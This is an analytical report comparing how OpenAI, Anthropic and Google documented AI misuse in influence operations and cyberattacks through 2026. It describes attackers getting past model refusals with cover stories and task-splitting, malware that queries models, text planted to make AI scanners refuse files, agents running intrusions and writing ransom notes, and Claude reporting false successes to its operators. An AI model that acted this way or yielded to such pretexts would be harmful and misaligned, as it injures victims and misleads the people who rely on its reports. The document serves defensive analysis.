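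Much of the wider programme aimed to silence critics, and the Breakout Scale has no category for an operation that succeeds by reducing how many people hear from someone. Judged by how far its posts spread, the programme failed. The user reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) had more than 300 shares or comments. The user also described provoking the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted his account and that many impostors appeared in searches for his name.

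### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic used the same scale in its September 2026 report to rate eight of the nine influence operations it covered. It placed one in Category 4, three in Category 3, three in Category 2 and one in Category 1. Its findings on reach were similar to OpenAI's. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and operations reached their widest real audiences through state media.

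GTG-54002 was a commercial operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It also had about 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters. Anthropic rated the operation only Category 2 because it found no evidence that the material had spread beyond the operation's own sites and accounts.

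Anthropic said it disrupted this network early, before it could build an audience. But most of the fake commenters dated from June and July 2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the network had at least four months to find readers. An early ban may have kept the rating down, but several thousand machine-written articles also seem to have attracted very little interest.

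GTG-04001 was much smaller and was rated 4. A Russian-speaking actor in Bangui, Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The Russian mercenary group Wagner had created and funded the station, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. The station broadcast the material every day, and local news outlets and Telegram channels spread it further.

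Anthropic linked this actor to Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology much more often than about any other Russian organisation, although OpenAI did not say who was behind the operation. If Politology was behind Dark Clark, each company's highest-rated operation came from the same experienced organisation.

Claude refused the Bangui actor's most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The actor switched to claims from anonymous sources, and the propaganda continued. The refusal may still have protected particular people from arrest or worse, but the Category 4 rating doesn't reflect that.

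Refusals also failed to stop GTG-84005, a Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and had profiles of voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Claude identified one of its dossiers as political defamation and refused some requests, so the actor negotiated milder wording and continued building. Anthropic put this operation in Category 2. The two actors' ratings differed because of distribution.

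The two companies' ratings are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic does not seem to apply the scale consistently. It gave a 3 to GTG-54006, a fake-news operation in Bangladesh, despite finding no evidence that its videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. That sounds more like Nimmo's Category 2. Anthropic gave no rating to four users who prepared material for Russian state media, although some of their work aired.

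Anthropic's rating of GTG-84006, an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement, may be its most misleading. Anthropic gave it a 2, one of its lower ratings, because the operation distributed its content through its own media and accounts. But the operation had an AI agent copy a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories.

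*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek a mass audience but doesn't capture those that work through personal relationships. It proposes a framework that would also account for conversations between people and AI. Anthropic had called for new measures of this kind in April 2025, but seventeen months later it still used the Breakout Scale to rate an operation that depended on private conversations.

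## Google's reports from January 2025 to November 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group issued six reports between January 2025 and November 2026. They are mainly about hackers, so they fill part of the gap OpenAI left when it stopped publishing hacking cases. In the first report, the group found that AI mostly saved hackers time. In the last, it described a system that found software flaws and attacked them with no human directing it.

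The table gives the strongest claim in each edition. The January 2025 wording comes from a later restatement by Google Threat Intelligence Group. The September 2026 wording comes from Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), and the November 2026 wording comes from its *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026).

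| Edition | Strongest claim | Main evidence | Model | GTIG's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Bad actors got "productivity gains, rather than novel capabilities" | Activity on Gemini | Gemini | Later editions repeat it as a plain finding |
| November 2025 | Attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" | Malware samples, one from attacks on Ukraine | Qwen in Ukraine, Gemini in an experimental case | Plain finding |
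| February 2026 | Attackers were "increasingly integrating" AI, without "breakthrough capabilities" | Gemini prompts, a few of them linked to later attacks | Mostly Gemini | No breakthrough "yet observed" |
| May 2026 | Criminals had "a zero-day exploit that we believe was developed with AI" | The exploit's code | Unknown, but probably not Gemini | "High confidence" that AI helped |
| September 2026 | No "fully autonomous pipelines against targets in the wild" so far | Mandiant investigations, an exposed server, Gemini activity | An AI coding chatbot in the main case | None "yet observed" |
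| November 2026 | Attackers automated the finding and exploiting of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" | An exposed server | Several, some of them run locally | Plain finding on the automation, tentative on the targets |

### Gemini's logs and attack investigations

One of GTIG's two kinds of evidence is Gemini's logs, which contain the hacker's prompts and the model's answers. Investigators can see whether Gemini refused, whether the hacker tried again with a different story, and what Gemini finally gave them. The logs are good evidence about Gemini's safeguards but, like OpenAI's, seldom show what happened next.

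Attack investigations start from evidence of an attack instead of records of model use. GTIG's analysts use Mandiant's findings from break-ins, collect malware, and look for servers that attackers have left open to the internet. They can sometimes establish that someone was harmed and that AI was involved. But if the model belonged to another company, Google has no record of the conversation and cannot tell how many requests the model refused.

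If Mandiant finds an AI-written script on a bank's server, the hacker may have asked Gemini for it first, been refused, and then used a competitor's model. Gemini's safeguard would have worked without preventing the theft.

Malware that calls a model while running has to contain the request it sends, and it normally contains the model's name too. PROMPTFLUX, the self-rewriting malware from 2025, called Gemini 1.5 Flash, and an Android program that GTIG analysed in May 2026 called Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Outsiders can match these cases to a model generation, which they cannot do with OpenAI's hacking cases. But both models are small and cheap, so their misuse reveals little about the safeguards on Google's most capable models.

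### Malware that calls a model

The November 2025 edition's strongest claim is that GTIG had, for the first time, seen malware query a language model in a live operation. In June 2025, GTIG found APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator while it asked Qwen in the background for Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy the user's documents. It then ran whatever commands Qwen returned and sent the results to the attackers.

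Fetching commands from a model was a new design, but any competent programmer could have written the same commands into the program, as makers of document-stealing malware have always done. Fetching them may make the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, because the text can differ each time. APT28 used the malware against real targets, but GTIG did not say how many computers it infected or what it took, so the case does not show how much harm followed or whether the model added to it.

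GTIG listed five such malware families and had seen three of them in real operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contained text meant to confuse AI-based security products and did not query a model. PROMPTFLUX was the only family GTIG tied to Gemini, and it was still experimental. One version was supposed to have Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour, but in another version the author had switched off the function that would install the new code.

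GTIG's staff described the shift with different degrees of confidence. The report's summary said that attackers "are deploying" AI-enabled malware. Sandra Joyce, the vice-president in charge of GTIG, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that they were "experimenting with deploying" it. Her version fits the five cases better.

The February 2026 edition was less alarming. GTIG reported wider use of AI in researching targets, writing phishing messages and coding, but nothing that fundamentally altered the threat. The edition's main advance was evidence linking one actor's prompts to an attack. A group that GTIG calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and account credentials. Soon afterwards, GTIG saw the group send phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. GTIG did not report whether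 any of the recipients fell for the emails.

### The zero-day exploit of May 2026

In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that prominent criminal hackers had planned a mass attack together. While analysing exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) connected with the plan, GTIG found a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. GTIG did not name the tool or the criminals.

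The script was useful only to someone who already had a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error, because the tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring a second check.

GTIG had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It had no chat logs, so it relied on the script, which contained many explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a severity score that the model had apparently made up, all in a tidy textbook style. These features are good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script, because a criminal has little reason to add tutorial-style comments to his own exploit and even less reason to invent a severity score.

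This is much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the code. GTIG based its case for AI discovery on the type of flaw. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, and they tend to miss code that runs without errors but contradicts its developer's intention. Language models are better at inferring that intention. That makes AI discovery plausible, but human researchers also find logic errors. GTIG's high confidence seems justified for the claim that AI wrote the exploit, but somewhat too high for the claim that AI found the flaw.

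GTIG did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. It gave no reason, though Google could presumably search Gemini's logs for something resembling the script.

No victims are known. GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw and thought that finding it early "may have prevented" the attack. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a short public announcement, is equally cautious. On the four levels of success, the exploit probably reached level 2, since GTIG treated it as working code. No harm, which would be level 3, has been confirmed. If anything stopped the attack, it was GTIG's investigation of the criminals, and no AI company's safeguard is known to have played a part.

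The same edition contains one of the series' few claims about level 4. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance". It did not say how many of the exploits worked or whether APT45 had used them against anyone.

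### From the six-hour campaign to exploit_agent

GTIG had still seen no fully autonomous attack by September 2026, but Mandiant had investigated an attack that came close. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud account, then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used these to plan, build and run, in less than six hours, a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations.

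The AI agents managed the scanning for weak systems, fixed errors and switched between internet addresses without human intervention. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's cloud account. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the scanning and theft followed prepared playbooks.

This is the clearest case of harm in the series, because Mandiant was investigating a real break-in and the campaign compromised third parties' credentials. Nobody knows how long the same attacker would have needed with ordinary scanning software, so it is unclear whether six hours was fast.

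Ten weeks later, GTIG announced that attackers had gone further. Its evidence came from a staging server, a machine on which an attacker prepares tools, that the operator had left exposed to the internet. The server held a framework called exploit_agent, which Help Net Security describes as a group of AI agents connected to several models. It worked in four steps:

1. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security update.
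2. It searched the changes for the flaw that the update had fixed.
3. It wrote an exploit for that flaw.
4. It ran the exploit.

Websites that have not yet installed an update are open to this kind of attack. It also suits language models. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that, according to GTIG, an attacker working on a fixed flaw can focus on a small amount of material, such as the code before and after the fix and the release notes. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much broader search.

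The evidence that AI was involved is firmer than it was in May. The framework was set up to call models, so GTIG did not have to infer their involvement from the style of the code. A comment in the configuration file labelled the models' access keys "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". NTN24 quotes another comment, an instruction to enter the keys "here, not in the chat". This wording may mean that the operator had a chatbot write the file.

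There is less evidence that the exploits worked. The server also contained data stolen from victims, so the operator had almost certainly harmed someone. But it held other scripts too, for guessing passwords, for installing webshells (small programs that give an attacker remote control of a web server), and for removing webshells that rival hackers had planted. He could have stolen the data with guessed passwords or an older tool rather than with exploit_agent.

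The victims' data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that GTIG published no verified list of victims and no count of successful break-ins. The framework examined access controls in Spectra, an add-on for WordPress websites, but this does not show that it broke into any site using Spectra. The comments in the configuration file were in Russian, which is weak evidence of who the operator was. The models included frontier systems and ones that the operator could run himself, but it is not clear whether Gemini was among them.

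Glavcom's *Російськомовні хакери вперше провели кібератаку силами ШІ*, an article based on Politico's reporting, notes that "first" is Google's own assessment and that researchers had already described other highly autonomous operations. GTIG's claim covers only finding and exploiting flaws, not every stage of an intrusion. Google was less restrained in its publicity, titling a short post *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* and using it to promote a Google security product.

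### Old weaknesses, attacked faster

exploit_agent was not the only such tool in use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published two weeks earlier, dealt with attackers' use of AI frameworks built for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of these frameworks, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports that GTIG also saw a framework called CAIRN in attacks on the American aerospace industry, and a modified version of a third, PentAGI, scanning many organisations in Asia.

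The attackers still relied on stolen passwords and out-of-date systems. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told Hindustan Times that they were mostly going after known problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". OpenAI had similarly remarked in 2025 that hackers were adding AI to old playbooks, but Google presented the extra speed as a serious danger in itself.

Exploits produced quickly did not always work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online. Help Net Security reports that they did not work and that defenders had to check each one. If models wrote them, as GTIG thought likely, they are hundreds of cases that reached level 1 but not level 2.

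GTIG also reported that the numbers of disclosed flaws and of exploits almost doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers' use of zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before jumping to 22 in August. AI may well have contributed to these increases, but the figures don't measure how much. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and the flaws they report are included in the number disclosed.

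### A wider view as well as a worse threat

The six conclusions come from surveys that differed in scope. The January 2025 finding concerned Gemini. By November 2025 GTIG was basing its findings on "the broader threat landscape", and it said the September and November 2026 editions covered Gemini and other companies' tools. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* lists Mandiant's investigations and activity in criminal communities among the sources for the September edition. Some of the more serious findings may have appeared simply because GTIG was looking in more places.

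Google's reports would be much less alarming if they relied only on Gemini's logs. PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen, and GTIG doesn't believe that Gemini helped with the zero-day. Mandiant found the six-hour campaign from the victim's side, and exploit_agent was discovered through an unprotected server. The September report does describe a Chinese espionage group that used Gemini to design its own automated attack framework. According to Help Net Security, the group tried to build the framework but got no further, and Google disabled the group's assets.

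The wider view probably doesn't account for the whole change. In February 2026 GTIG had seen advertisements for criminal AI agents but no evidence of their use in real attacks. By November it had several cases, and the September and November editions drew on much the same sources. The most natural explanation is that automated attacks increased over those months. The exact order of events is less certain, because exploit_agent was discovered only through its operator's carelessness, and someone more careful could have been running a similar system in the spring.

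Google's reports are fairly strong evidence that attackers can do more with AI than they could in January 2025. They are much weaker evidence about which models account for the change, because in the most serious cases GTIG either did not know which model the attackers used or reported a mix of models.

### How Gemini's refusals fared

The logs show people getting past Gemini's refusals with simple stories. In the November 2025 edition, the hacker who claimed to be in a hacking competition got the help that Gemini had just denied him. An Iranian state group in the same edition was also refused help while developing malware, and pretended to be a student finishing a university project or someone writing an article. The group then pasted in a script that contained the address of its control server and the key to its encrypted traffic. GTIG used these details to disrupt the wider campaign, which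 did the group more damage than Gemini's refusals are known to have done.

Google said it had strengthened both the model and its classifiers after these cases. Three months later, GTIG reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had posed as a security researcher to get Gemini to help plan tests against specific American targets. In May, another Chinese group told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine the software in internet routers. Hackers evidently still thought a false identity was worth trying, but GTIG didn't report how Gemini responded in either case, so it is impossible to tell whether the changes had made the trick less effective.

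Refusal worked better against UNC795, a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week. GTIG said that Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create tools that broke Google's rules. But the group still relied on Gemini throughout its attacks for tasks such as research and fixing code, presumably because it found the permitted help useful.

Google also reported an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning abilities by sending it more than 100,000 prompts. It said its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected the hidden reasoning that the prompts were meant to extract. This is the clearest case in the series of a safeguard working during misuse rather than after it, although the target was Google's intellectual property rather than a member of the public.

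Some malware sends a model requests that look harmless, so the model has little reason to refuse them. HONESTCUE, which GTIG found in September 2025, prompted Gemini for code that would download and run another program. GTIG acknowledged that the prompt was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to look malicious without its context. PROMPTSPY, the Android program from the May 2026 edition, gave Gemini a harmless role and a description of the phone's screen, then requested the locations of the buttons. It used the answers to tap and swipe on the victim's phone. Google responded by disabling the assets behind the program.

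Ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew article on the September 2026 edition, describes how a group called TeamPCP used AI refusals to hide malicious code. The group added text about biological and nuclear weapons to the code. When an AI security scanner reached that text, its safety rules made it refuse to process the file, and the code escaped inspection.

Google usually says of the 2026 cases that the activity triggered Gemini's protections and that the company disabled the accounts. Ynet reports a similar statement for September, and GTIG wrote much the same in February. This does not mean that the hackers got nothing useful from Gemini. GTIG also wrote that Gemini "provided safety responses" in the hacking-competition case.

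## Anthropic's two intrusion cases of 2025

In Anthropic's two best-known cases from 2025, attackers used Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic could examine what the attackers had asked Claude to do, but it published almost nothing from the victims' side. Google's analysts, by contrast, often knew what had happened to a victim but not which model the attacker had used.

Both cases involved Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. It can run a command, read the result and choose the next one, whereas a hacker using a chatbot would have to type each suggested command.

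### The extortion case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) opens with a criminal labelled GTG-2002, who stole organisations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic thought the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code used as a guide. It listed preferred methods of attack and gave a cover story, that the user was testing network security under official support contracts. Claude Code then worked on every stage of the operation:

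1. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the machines through which staff connect to an office network from outside, and identified the vulnerable ones.
2. During break-ins, it picked out the most important servers and collected login credentials.
3. It altered hacking tools so that antivirus software would not recognise them, and tried other methods when the first ones failed.
4. It extracted and sorted the stolen data, which included bank details, medical records and documents covered by US arms-export rules.
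5. It analysed each victim's finances to set a ransom and wrote a note with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up "profit plans" that covered other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

Anthropic wrote in its findings that ransom demands occasionally exceeded $500,000, but later gave a range of $75,000 to $500,000. It did not say whether anyone paid.

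It is also unclear when the activity stopped, because Anthropic banned the accounts but did not say when. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* places the campaign in July, while Anthropic later dated its findings to June. Either way, the criminal had time to attack many organisations before losing access.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the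 number at four, which would be about 13% of the targets.

The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies used ordinary open-source hacking tools, which the attackers had connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It also kept records so that another operator could take over.

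People chose the targets, decided what data to take, and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack and using stolen credentials. Anthropic estimated in a summary post that people made perhaps four to six of these decisions in each campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

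Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At the operation's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than a person could type them. Claude also took in far more data than it produced as text, so Anthropic inferred that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

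This is good evidence that software rather than a person was sending most of the requests. It is much weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because Anthropic described the figure as a share of tactical operations in one place, total effort in another and the whole campaign in a third. If the figure measured working time, the human share would be only about 4%, based on the examples in the report. If it included the work of building the framework, the human share could be well above 20%. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it.

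Claude also reported false successes, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that most of the attempted break-ins failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic has not said how many failures resulted from Claude's mistakes.

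### How far the attackers got

| Level | Extortion case | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model gave the help asked for | Yes, up to and including the ransom notes | Yes, once the operators had posed as security testers |
| 2. The product worked | Yes, the criminal got into networks and took data | Sometimes, since some exploits and credentials worked and others did not |
| 3. A target was harmed | Yes, through data theft, but no ransom payment is known | Yes, in a handful of intrusions |
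| 4. The harm exceeded what the actor could have done without the model | Probably, but Anthropic did not measure it | Probably in speed and scale, but Anthropic estimated only the labour saved |

The level 3 entries rely on Anthropic's own account and can't be turned into comparable success rates. The 17 organisations in the extortion case are possible victims found by scanning thousands of machines, while the 30 in the espionage case are targets the operators picked.

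For level 4, Graham gave a preliminary estimate that one operator using Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. That would be a large saving in labor, but a Chinese state-sponsored group could presumably have found ten hackers. A lone extortionist would have had much more trouble finding them, so the argument for uplift is stronger in the August case, even though Anthropic gave no number there and referred only to "an entire cybercriminal team".

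Graham also said GTG-1002 had used no fundamentally new attack techniques. The campaign might not have counted as a serious advance under OpenAI's test of novel capability.

### Refusal

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed in both cases, but the failure in the extortion case looks worse. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing clients' defences, and real security firms make similar requests with the same tools. The operators also spread the attack over many accounts and small tasks, so that no single copy of Claude received the whole plan. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that any request to look for vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag, but blocking every flagged request would stop a great deal of defensive work.

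The extortionist made a similar claim about security testing, but no authorised test involves ransom notes that demand Bitcoin and threaten to publish patients' records. Claude wrote the notes even though their purpose was obvious from the text.

Anthropic did not report how many requests Claude refused in either case. Refusal does work against people who don't disguise what they want. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) describes asking Claude Code outright for a hacking program, which it "bluntly refused" to write.

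### Detection speed

Anthropic found the extortionist through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which analysts search for suspicious activity instead of waiting for an alert. It did not say how long this took. It then began developing a classifier for this type of operation and added a new detection method to its standard enforcement process.

Graham testified that Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, after one of its automated systems triggered a human investigation. These systems include classifiers and rules that search for known patterns.

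The new classifier may have helped, but Anthropic did not say which system detected the attack. GTG-1002 was also unusually conspicuous, and Anthropic said that its sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Another Chinese actor, described in the August report, had used Claude over a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic also found that campaign by ad hoc hunting. A fast, heavily automated attack may be easier to notice than a patient hacker who asks for advice and scripts, so the shorter detection time does not prove that Anthropic's detection had improved.

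The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, considered two weeks a fast response given how hard the campaign was to detect. But it pointed out that the attackers could keep using the model in the meantime. The delay matters because Claude can find and exploit a flaw in an afternoon.

### Enforcement

After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. Some accounts could therefore have stayed active for more than three weeks after the first attack.

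The bans stopped the operators from using Claude but could not remove them from networks they had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its network access to other teams for longer operations, and those teams might not have needed Claude. Anthropic also notified the affected organisations, which probably helped them more than the bans did.

Anthropic did not say whether the extortionist or GTG-1002 came back with new accounts or moved to another model.

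The August report includes one case in which enforcement came early enough to keep attackers off Claude. On 22 October 2024, a North Korean group known for hiding malware in fake job tests opened four Claude accounts. Automated systems immediately banned two of them, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt. The group had used internet addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to North Korea. Its wider campaign continued, however, and compromised more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers.

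### The dispute over GTG-1002

The November report drew doubt almost immediately. Some researchers called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Much of the criticism was about missing evidence. Reports on hacking campaigns normally list technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses and digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their systems for the same attack. Anthropic published none for GTG-1002. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another specialist, known as djnn, who complained that Anthropic had not identified the tools or the kind of information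 stolen.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. This may well have helped those partners, but it left everyone else unable to check Anthropic's account or, as Murray pointed out, to find out whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic had been more open in August, when it published the website and email addresses of a criminal selling ransomware.

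The autonomy figure was just as hard to check. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but noted that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were. Dan Tentler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, doubted that attackers could get results from these models that other users could not.

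Anthropic reported that Claude was not very reliable for the attackers either, which partly answers Tentler. The campaign was also technically plausible. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Easterly's questions remain mostly unanswered. Klein conceded that the operation was "not fully automatic", and Graham described in general terms what people had approved, but neither gave a count of interventions or failed steps that would let outsiders test the 80 to 90% estimate.

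Errors made some figures more dramatic. Anthropic said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The SANS Institute repeated the uncorrected figure after the December hearing. VentureBeat cited Anthropic's report for the claim that traditional campaigns needed 10 to 15 skilled operators, but the report does not contain that claim.

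Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The security specialist Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

Anthropic did have something to gain. It used the case to recommend AI for cyber defence, and Graham used it in Congress to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. But the report also disclosed that attackers had got past Claude's safeguards with a simple cover story and that Claude had invented results, details that a report written only for marketing would probably have left out. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta had released open-weight models.

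Congress publicized the case without testing Anthropic's account of it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) restated the company's findings in its letter asking Anthropic to testify. Magaziner then described the campaign as an attack "against our country", although Graham's written statement listed the targets only as foreign governments and global companies.

China's foreign ministry also disputed who was responsible, saying that Anthropic had made its accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. Anthropic said it based the accusation on the network the attackers used to hide their location, their choice of targets, and working hours that matched the Chinese office day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Hackers can fake their working hours fairly easily.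 The other two grounds could be stronger, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying evidence, and Klein said he could not disclose everything.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they had wanted to be seen. Graham said they had chosen Claude for its advanced coding and agentic abilities. His explanation seems more likely, since they tried hard to hide their location and activities.

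No victim or outside investigator appears to have publicly confirmed the GTG-1002 intrusions, so critics who asked for evidence of that campaign still don't have it. But later events have made such attacks much easier to believe. Mandiant investigated a six-hour campaign in 2026, and Anthropic reported that September that GTG-1002's method had spread to other actors. Critics who thought the models couldn't carry out such an attack now look mistaken.

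### From March to November 2025

Anthropic's most prominent case in March 2025 was a commercial influence service that used Claude to decide when fake social media accounts should like, share or comment on posts. Eight months later, Anthropic reported that Claude had carried out most of an espionage campaign. Stronger models, new agent tools and better detection could each have contributed to the change.

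Better detection explains part of the sudden appearance of serious hacking in Anthropic's reports. The nine-month campaign against Vietnam appeared in a report from August 2025, so it must have begun by about the end of 2024. The ransomware seller had been active since at least January. Serious hacking was therefore already under way when Anthropic published its March report, and it emerged less suddenly than the order of the published cases suggests. The influence service is also a poor baseline for what Claude could do, because its operators had no reason to break into a network.

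Klein's description of the hackers alone is a fairer comparison. He told CyberScoop that in March they were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations to build malware or phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to produce scripts faster, and by September one group was using it to run much of an attack. Anthropic may have missed earlier attacks like the September one, but nothing it published about the Vietnamese campaign suggests that Claude did more than give advice, analyse data and write code.

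The effect of the tools is hard to separate from that of the models because attackers got better versions of both at almost the same time. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 and made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, on the same day it released its Claude 4 models. Anthropic said that the GTG-1002 attack depended on more capable models, their ability to work in loops with little supervision, and access to outside software, often through MCP. It did not name the model version in either intrusion case, so outsiders cannot tell how much the newer models mattered. The cleanest test would be to run GTG-1002's framework with an older model, but no one has published one.

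Agent tools are the most likely reason that Claude's role changed from adviser to operator. Without a way to run commands, hackers would have had to copy and paste the output of even a much better model. But the tools would have been of limited use with a weak model. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that models had been unable to complete most basic cybersecurity tasks two years earlier, and that by 2025 they were beating people in some competitions. Even then, Claude made enough mistakes that GTG-1002's operators had to check its results. An older model would probably have made more, and with enough mistakes, checking the results would have taken longer than doing the work by hand.

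## Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic wrote about the extortion case and GTG-1002 at length because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to what most hackers want from Claude. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which the company published in June 2026, is closer to a survey. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

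Automated safeguards flagged some of these accounts, and the threat intelligence team that Klein leads found others. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the 832 are only some of those Anthropic banned for hacking. The study does not give the full number.

The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods hackers use. The catalogue groups hundreds of techniques, such as sending a phishing email, under 14 "tactics", or goals, such as getting into a network. Across the 832 accounts, the researchers recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

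Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- "Threat" (up to 35 points) covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Claude itself graded the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
- "Vulnerability" (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could help and how the user reached it. Claude Code and the API score highest because they can automate actions.
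- "Impact" (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

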